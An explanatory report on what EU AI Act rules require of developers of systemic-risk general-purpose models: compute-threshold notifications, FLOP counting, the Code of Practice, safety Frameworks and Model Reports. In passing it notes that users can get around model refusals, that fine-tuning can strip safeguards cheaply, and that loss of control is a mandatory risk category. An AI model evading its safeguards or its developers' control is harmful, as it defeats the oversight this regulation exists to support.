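# What developers of the most advanced AI models must tell the EU AI Office, and what the Office does with it

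## What are the notification duty and the Model Report?

The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its articles deal with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. One chapter deals with the models that those products are built on, and puts extra duties on companies that develop the most capable models.

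Those companies tell the EU about a new model mainly through two documents. A developer uses a notification to inform the European Commission that a model has crossed, or is going to cross, a size limit in the Act. It uses a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) to explain what risks it looked for in the model, what it found and what it did about them. The law requires the notification, while the Model Report comes from a voluntary code of practice that most of the relevant companies have signed.

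Both documents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, but only the Commission can enforce its rules on models.

### Which models and which companies

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses the amount of computing that went into training as a proxy. As a rough test, its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers.

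The Act calls the developer a "provider". Its definition, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Placing on the market means first making the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy and AI governance association IAPP, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. There is some tension between this exclusion and the notification duty, which can begin while a model is still in training.

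"Systemic risk" has a special meaning here. The European Commission explains it as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The yardstick therefore moves as the technology does. For concrete examples of such harm one has to look at the code of practice. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that providers following the code must always assess:

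- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over the model
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Nobody can measure a model's systemic risk directly, so the Act again uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, 100 times the threshold for counting as general-purpose. In July 2025, CSET put GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above 10^25 FLOP. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. The Commission says the 10^25 threshold is under review.

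### One legal duty and one voluntary commitment

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties, which the Act sets out in two different places.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. This duty applies to every provider of a systemic-risk model, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice.

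Article 55 is much vaguer. It requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. CSET observed that it is unclear what assessing and mitigating systemic risk means in practice. None of these four duties requires providers to send the Commission a risk report on each model.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides the detail. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, which introduces the Model Report, is only for providers of systemic-risk models.

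A company that signs this chapter first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing policy for all its models that sets out how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it will accept. Then, for each systemic-risk model, it writes a Model Report justifying the conclusion that the risks are acceptable by that standard. Although the company chooses the standard itself, CSET thinks the arrangement still constrains it somewhat, because a provider that has set its limits in advance cannot quietly loosen them just before a launch. The company can revise the Framework, but according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version unredacted.

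### What signing the Code does in law

Signing does not change what the Act requires. It changes how a provider shows that it complies, and where the AI Office looks first.

The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for signatories to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A missing or very thin Model Report would therefore presumably count against a signatory, even though Article 55 doesn't mention such a report.

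Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Such a presumption would mean that regulators assume whoever follows the Code also complies with the Act. CSET wrote in July 2025, before this amendment, that signatories get one. In EU product law, the presumption normally comes from following harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A recital explains a law and does not bind anyone by itself, but its wording here is clear. Following the Code gives a company good evidence of compliance and a friendlier starting point with the regulator, but the AI Office could still conclude that the company has breached Article 55.

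Signatories may also withdraw from the Code at any time. They may opt out of a chapter, but then they lose the benefit of the Code for the duties that chapter covers. If the AI Office updates the text, signatories are invited to sign the new version. The Commission said that the AI Office would not necessarily treat a company as having broken its commitments if it had not implemented all of them immediately after signing.

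Companies that don't sign the Code must still meet all the obligations in Article 55. The Commission wants them to report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's measures. It also warns that these companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

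### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, plus xAI for a single chapter. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and some smaller firms. The Euronews journalist Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. The list contains only current names, so it does not show why the number fell.

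Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter. TechInformed reported that xAI accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". The company has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way, but it has made the same commitment as the other signatories to send Model Reports.

Many of the 22 companies on the list will probably never send a Model Report, because the Safety and Security chapter is optional for a provider that neither has a systemic-risk model nor intends to develop one. The Commission does not indicate which of the smaller firms took on the chapter.

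Meta is not on the list of signatories. It announced in the summer of 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe is taking the wrong path on AI. No Chinese developer is on the list either, so the companies behind DeepSeek and Qwen have not promised to send Model Reports. European businesses use their models. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), described how Siemens was building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product lifecycle management software. A Chinese developer that places a model above the compute threshold on the EU market must notify the Commission, as any other developer must, but does not have to send a Model Report.

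News coverage from August 2026 can be confusing because a second code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, was also in the news. About 190 organizations signed that code, including Meta. Chinese model developers did not sign it either. The code belongs to a different part of the Act, and Meta's signature on it has nothing to do with Model Reports.

The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it. That seems fair as a count of companies, though Meta is the obvious American exception.

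### The dates, and what the 2026 amendment changed

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers that place a new model on the market after that day must comply from the start, while providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

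During the first year, the AI Office could ask providers for information but could not compel them to give it. It relied on informal exchanges about how providers assess and reduce risk, which it calls technical compliance dialogues and says are still its first choice. Its formal powers started on schedule. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

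The 2027 date gives extra time to all four models that CSET named as examples, because their developers released them before August 2025. The extra time probably matters less than it might appear, because developers replace their leading models quickly and few of the models that have it will still be among the most advanced when it runs out.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes certain uses in sensitive areas, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers began. The law firm Steptoe (2026) notes that it does not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The amendments leave unchanged the articles between Articles 50 and 56, which classify models and set their providers' duties, and those between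 Articles 77 and 95, which contain the Commission's powers over model providers.

Two of the changes are closely related to this subject. First, the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding legal measure. Under the new Article 56(6), it assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. Second, the AI Office gained new powers over AI systems, including inspections of business premises. These powers apply to products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model, but they do not extend the Office's powers over the model itself.

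### The documents side by side

Providers submit their documents through EU SEND, the Commission's secure transfer platform. The AI Office can receive several documents besides the notification and the Model Report. In the table, "automatic" means that the provider must act, or the Commission expects it to act, without a request.

| Document | Who sends it | What triggers it | Automatic or on request |
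|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Every provider of a systemic-risk model | The model meets the compute threshold, or the provider knows that it will | Automatic |
| Framework | Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter | The signatory confirms its Framework or updates it | Automatic |
| Model Report | Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter | The signatory places a systemic-risk model on the market, or the model's risks change | Automatic |
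| Report on compliance measures | Providers that have not signed the Code | The Act's duties apply to the provider's model | Automatic |
| Serious incident report | Every provider of a systemic-risk model | A model causes, or contributes to, a serious harm listed in the Act | Automatic |
| Technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models, except free and open-source models without systemic risk | The AI Office asks for it | On request |

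## When must a developer notify the Commission, and what does it send?

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will take more than 10^25 FLOP. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they usually know this before training begins. The notification can be short. It mainly consists of the estimated training compute and an explanation of how the developer arrived at that estimate.

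### Which models trigger the duty

Article 51 of the AI Act defines the systemic-risk category, and Article 52 sets out the procedure. Under the current text, which the European Commission has put online as *Article 51*, a model belongs in the category if the Commission designates it or if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

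The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, so the Commission does not have to test the model first. A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong for its model must provide the evidence.

The Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators. Until it does, compute is the only measure that triggers a notification, apart from a special rule for companies that modify someone else's model. A company could therefore use less than 10^25 FLOP to build a model that rivals the best ones and not have to notify the Commission. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says it does not expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or follow the safety and security rules, unless it has itself designated the model.

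### When the two weeks begin

The two weeks run from when the requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that a large training run takes considerable planning and that the company has to set aside the computing power in advance. The company can therefore tell before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold.

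Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the duty to notify can arise even earlier, before the large pre-training run in which a model acquires its general abilities from a huge amount of data. Providers plan this run in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before starting it and to notify within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. A notification may be due as soon as a provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold, even if the provider is not certain.

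These guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that waits until its model has crossed the threshold is taking a risk.

It is still debatable when a company "knows" that a model will cross the threshold, because companies may cut training runs short, extend them or abandon them. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed that a company should notify when it commits resources to pre-training, and asked for more clarity on what counts as reasonable certainty that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission's in-house science service published their study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, without endorsing the collection's contents. The phrase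 in the guidelines, "reasonably likely", sounds like a lower standard than reasonable certainty, so a cautious company would follow that one.

If the first estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the provider must keep tracking its compute use for as long as it develops the model, including after release. Companies now do a lot of training after pre-training, and all of it counts toward the total.

The Commission treats everything that a provider builds on one large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells later versions under new names, because nobody has yet found a good boundary between a small update and a new model. So a launch with a new version number doesn't necessarily require a new notification, and a version released today can still benefit from the extra time until August 2027 if it descends from a model that was on the market before August 2025. Outsiders often can't tell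 whether a version qualifies for the extra time, since, as the Commission acknowledges, that may depend on unpublished details of the training.

The first notifications were due on 16 August 2025, two weeks after the duties began to apply. That deadline covered companies that had trained, were training or planned to train a systemic-risk model, if they intended to place it on the market after 2 August. It is harder to say whether the duty also covers models that a company never releases, which a later section discusses.

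### What the notification contains

Article 52 does not spell out what information proves that a model meets the condition. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks in particular for:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25)
- a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information

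The provider can also argue that the model should not be in the systemic-risk category. Doing so makes the notification much longer, because the Commission then wants to know what the model can do or is likely to be able to do.

Without such arguments, a notification might be only a page long. The provider doesn't have to describe the model's risks, the tests it has run or the safeguards it plans. The AI Office learns that a large model is coming and roughly how large it is, and can then start asking questions.

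In August 2025 the European Commission gave providers an AI Office email address for notifications and said practical guidance was available. Providers now use EU SEND instead, and the Commission offers technical guidance on it. A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU, before placing a model on the market. The representative can submit the documents on the provider's behalf.

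A signatory of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter must also have confirmed its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### How to count training compute

The guidelines have an annex on counting. Providers may use any method, and the annex describes two common ones.

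The hardware method starts from the chips. The provider multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they run in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second (H) and the share of that peak speed that the chips achieve on average (U):

C = N × L × H × U

The Commission gives the example of a language model whose developer used 370,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation. This gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If a company uses different numbers of chips at different times, it calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

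The architecture method starts from the model. The provider works out how many operations the model needs to process its training data once, and multiplies by the number of passes. For large language models of the usual "dense" kind, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, there is a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments the model learns from. The formula multiplies by 6 because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For those models, the formula gives too high a result if P is the total number of parameters, so the provider has to count the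 operations the model actually performs.

The Commission's general rule is that providers should include in the total all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the annex gives examples.

| Counts toward 10^25 FLOP | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Fine-tuning and other later training by the same provider | Research experiments that only taught the staff something |
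| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of existing models whose weights the provider merges or builds on | Training of a larger "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate |
| | Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

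Synthetic data is text or other material that a program generates for training. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. If the company discards all the data from a failed experiment, it doesn't have to count that compute.

The exception for parent models could matter a great deal in distillation, where a company trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Suppose the parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, then used 10^24 FLOP to generate training data, and the smaller model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on that data. Because the parent's own training doesn't count, the smaller model's total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, although the model may have picked up much of the parent's ability. The parent's developer would have to notify the Commission if it placed the parent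 on the market, but no notification would be required for the smaller model, which would enter the category only if the Commission designated it.

All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so training with less precise numbers saves time and money but doesn't reduce the figure a company reports.

The provider must believe, in its best judgment, that its estimate is accurate to within 30%, and it must document its assumptions and uncertainties. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify yet, even though the real total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25 within the permitted error. It must monitor its compute use closely.

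The AI Office will often have trouble checking these figures from outside. Erben and colleagues discuss how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared training runs, and suggest comparing the results of different measurement methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Comparing methods is probably the easiest, since a company that reports a figure from the architecture method should also have records of how long its chips ran.

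### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a dense model with 200 billion parameters and wants to train it on 10 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 20% above the threshold. Suppose also that the company's computing cluster achieves 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which would take about 8,100 H100 chips at the peak speed and utilisation in the Commission's example. The training run would then take 3 million seconds, or almost 35 days.

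If the company fixes its plan on the day training starts, the dates are as follows:

| Day | Compute used so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The company fixes the plan and starts training |
| 14 | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | The notification is due |
| 29 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | The model crosses the threshold |
| 35 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Training ends |
| 43 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | The notification would be due if only the crossing counted |

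The words "becomes known that it will be met" make the deadline 29 days earlier in this case. The Commission hears about the model when the company has done about 40% of the training. Otherwise, it might not have heard until a week after training had ended. In practice it should often hear sooner, because companies tend to settle their plans before a run begins. If this company had made its estimate 30 days before the start of training, the notification would have been due 16 days before the start.

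With a 30% margin, the true total could be anywhere between 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model might be below the threshold. The company must notify anyway, because its estimate is above the threshold. If the company has signed the Safety and Security chapter and notifies on day 14, it must confirm its Framework by day 42.

The Commission wants providers to keep tracking a model's compute because later training can push it over the threshold. A slightly smaller model, with 160 billion parameters and the same data, would take an estimated 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so no notification would be due. If the company later decided to use another 10^24 FLOP to improve the model's reasoning, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^25. The two-week notification period would start when the company made that decision, even if the model had been on sale for months.

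### Arguing that a model does not belong in the category

A provider can use its notification to argue that its model "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks. The most promising argument is that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without such capabilities can't present them.

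The provider has to supply whatever it knows about the model's capabilities at that point. If training hasn't finished, this means forecasts, such as benchmark scores predicted from the results of smaller models. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as the architecture, the training data and techniques, the tools the model will use and the amount of text it can handle at once. If the provider disputes the presumption, its arguments must be substantiated well enough to be "manifestly calling into question" that presumption.

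The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notification, a level of capability that it says is not fixed. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model slightly above 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better chance of avoiding the systemic-risk classification today than in 2023, because the most advanced models are now much further ahead of it.

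A company can't avoid this category by pointing to safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests. The Commission considers that the model still poses the risk and the company is only controlling it. That seems right, because users can sometimes get around safeguards, and someone who obtains a copy of the model can often remove them.

If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision and lets the provider respond. The provider can also see the Commission's file, and the Commission must give reasons for its final decision. A provider may send new information after the notification, such as test results from the finished model.

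Contesting the classification does not suspend any duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so even a provider with a good case may have to assess and reduce systemic risks for some time before it gets an answer. Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or if the original information turns out to have been incomplete or misleading.

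### Models that the Commission designates itself

The Commission can also put a model in the category on its own initiative. It has had this power since 2 August 2025.

The Commission can use this power to designate a model if it learns that the provider should have notified it but did not. The provider may also face a fine. Its duties count as having applied from the moment the model met the condition, so it gains no legal advantage by failing to notify.

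The other use is for models that are as capable or influential as the leading ones but haven't crossed the compute threshold. For these, the Commission relies on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, including how autonomously a model can act and which tools it can use. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. Only such a decision can make a small distilled model like the one described above subject to these duties.

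The Commission can act alone or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), it appointed 60 people to the panel for two-year terms, and their areas of expertise include model classification and compute measurement. The panel was not in place until June 2026, so the Commission had to find such models without it for most of the first year.

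A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52 gives this right only to providers of models designated under Annex XIII. It sets out no similar procedure for a model that entered the category by crossing 10^25 FLOP and has since fallen behind the leading models. In time, most models in the category could be in this position. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

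### When a company modifies someone else's model

Most companies that take an existing model and train it further for their own purposes don't have to notify anyone. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the further training used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

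If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modification passes this test, the law presumes the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company that modified it must then notify the Commission and follow the other rules for systemic-risk models.

For the model in the worked example, a third of the original compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A company with an equally powerful cluster would take almost 12 days to use that much. A company that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

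The test is relative because further training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. With a fixed limit, a company could retrain a small model very heavily before it counted as the provider. But a relative limit also rises with the compute used to train the original, so someone who modifies a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train can use up to 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold for a new model, without counting as the provider of the modified model.

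The bigger weakness is that some dangerous changes, such as removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, take a tiny fraction of the original compute. The guidelines leave some room to count such changes, since they call the one-third figure "indicative" and the underlying question is whether systemic risk has changed significantly. But the European Commission presents the figure as the dividing line in its general FAQ, and most companies will presumably read it that way. The Commission says that few modifications may reach that threshold at present.

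A company can also reach the threshold by building on a smaller model. Suppose it takes a freely available model that was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Because it added half as much compute as the original training used, it becomes the provider of the modified model. The counting rules include the compute used to train existing weights that a company builds on, so the total would appear to be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

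In one case, a company can become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution, and another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider.

### The review of the 10^25 threshold

The threshold dates from 2023, when few models were close to it. The European Commission wrote in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models. It expected this might change and promised to monitor developments.

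Training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, according to another paper called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). At that pace, the largest runs become 16 times larger in two years, and a fixed threshold that once covered the leading models soon covers many ordinary ones too.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter warned about this when the Commission published the Code in July 2025. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, they say they wrote it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the rules. They thought that 10^25 FLOP might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to use the tools it has:

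- update the threshold
- set up a fast and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption
- explore thresholds that use capabilities or other factors besides compute
- state in its enforcement priorities that the duties only cover risks specific to the most advanced models

The case for raising the threshold follows from the Act's definition, which covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model that was impressive in 2023 no longer does. A threshold that is too low also burdens smaller companies with duties meant for the leaders, and gives the AI Office more models than it can examine properly. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Their motive is partly commercial, but Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher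 known for warning about the dangers of AI, also supported a revision.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Training methods keep improving, so a model trained with that much compute today can do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023. If the older model was worth checking for risks such as help with biological weapons, there seems little reason to exempt the newer, more capable one. Keeping the threshold also gives companies certainty, and a provider whose model is clearly less capable than the most advanced ones can contest its classification.

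Much of this disagreement is about whether "systemic risk" should mean a fixed level of danger or being among the most advanced models. The Act uses the second meaning, which favours raising the threshold. Leaving the threshold too low would do little harm if developers only had to send a short notice when a model crossed it, but they also take on all the duties of Article 55. Contesting the classification is a poor substitute for an updated threshold as long as the Commission has no deadline to decide and the duties apply in the meantime.

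Others would replace compute or add to it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticised the Act's reliance on "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" and saw it as a departure from the original proposal's technology-neutral approach. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study in which the Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests counting a model's users as a further sign of risk. The compute measure also leaves out the extra calculation newer models do while answering, which can improve their results considerably.

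Replacing compute altogether would be hard to reconcile with the notification duty. A company can estimate compute before training starts, but it can't count users before release and can only forecast how capable the model will be. *Training Compute Thresholds* also says that compute is a useful indicator of a model's capabilities and risks. Raising the compute threshold for early notice and designating more small but capable models would probably fit the Act best.

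The Commission has not chosen any of these options. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which it adopts itself under powers the Act gives it. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date. In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief the member states on its plans at the AI Board's 18 September meeting. The Commission's list of Board meetings shows none that month, and the next took place on 24 October. Shortly before then, the European Commission (2025) released six external studies, including the one by Erben and colleagues, to help it classify models.

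The threshold in the Act is still 10^25 FLOP. Experts and governments had urged the Commission to change it, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months.

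## What is in a Safety and Security Model Report, and when does it arrive?

A Model Report is a developer's written case that one model's systemic risks are acceptable. It contains the developer's test results, a description of its safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model. The developer should give the AI Office the report by the day the model goes on the EU market, but can sometimes send the full version up to 15 business days later.

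The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio and other experts, divides its Safety and Security chapter into ten commitments, each with numbered measures. Commitment 1 covers the Framework and Commitment 7 covers the Model Report.

### The Framework

Besides the company's general approach to systemic risk, the Framework must cover several points under Measure 1.1:

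- when the company runs quick extra tests on a model, for instance after a certain amount of training
- how it decides whether a risk is acceptable
- which safeguards it would need at each level of risk
- when it expects its models to reach a higher level
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model
- who in the company is responsible for systemic risk
- how it updates the Framework

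Measure 4.1 requires risk levels, called tiers, for each of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The company defines the tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and decides where each one begins. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. In it, a model reaches the cyber tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the developer must also check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities, and monitor for misuse. METR cautions that these safeguards may not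 be enough for the tier.

The tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are less exact. A model is in the second of three cyber tiers if it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing obstacles to larger attacks, and two careful people could disagree about whether a model does that. OpenAI describes no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The Code lets companies use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four mandatory ones, which include harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore seems to fall short here, unless the version it sends to the AI Office goes further than the public one.

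Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that management, and giving the board assurance that it works. One way to comply is to give the monitoring job to an executive who does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this measure because it most needs clarification, and includes a detailed checklist. At OpenAI, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

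A signatory must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after the notification and no later than two weeks before release. The Framework counts as confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. Under Measure 1.4, the company must then give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days. A company that notifies early in training will therefore send its Framework months before release, while one that notifies just before a launch might send it only a week ahead. Established developers will usually have a Framework before they start a new model, so the four-week limit mainly matters for a company's first one.

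Measure 1.3 requires the company to assess its Framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works. The company checks whether the Framework still suits its models and whether it has followed the Framework, and records any departures and the reasons for them. Measure 1.4 covers the Framework and its updates but doesn't mention these assessments, so the Office would apparently have to ask for the record of departures.

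### Forecasts of the next risk tier

For every risk with tiers, the company must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. For example, if its most dangerous model for cyberattacks is in tier 1, the company must estimate when it will have one beyond tier 1.

The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A company might write that it expects to pass tier 1 between March and September 2027, or that it sees a 20% chance of this by March and a 60% chance by the end of the year. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may use surveys or estimates produced with other providers. Measure 3.5 also requires "best efforts" to collect relevant evidence by monitoring models after release.

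These forecasts could be among the most useful things the AI Office receives because, unlike with notifications, the Office can learn from them about a dangerous capability in advance, possibly before the company starts training the model that will have it.

Forecasts from different companies are hard to compare, however, because each company defines its own tiers. A company that sets its next tier very high will forecast a later date than a competitor making the same progress. Companies also don't guarantee their forecasts. According to the Code's recitals, the Office will understand that information about future developments may change.

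A common method would help, and signatories could agree on one in the Signatory Taskforce, which they set up and the AI Office chairs. The European Commission describes the Taskforce's purpose as helping signatories apply the Code coherently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) mentions no decision on forecasts in its summary of the meeting on 17 July 2026. The safety subjects it covers are the Office's presentation of ways to use data on how people use released models, and the participants' discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses in Frameworks.

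A marginal-risk clause covers situations in which a company considers making its models more capable because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The clauses also make forecast dates less informative, because the Office can be less certain that the promised safeguards will be ready when a model reaches the tier.

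### The model and the reasons for releasing it

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment under Measure 1.2. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The Model Report documents this process and its result.

Measure 7.1 covers the model itself. The company gives a high-level description of:

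- the model's architecture, training method and training data
- its capabilities and its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave
- its affordances, such as the tools it can use
- how it differs from the company's other models
- its different versions, and how their risks and safeguards differ

The company also describes how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models. If its own engineers use the model for their research, the company should therefore include that in the report.

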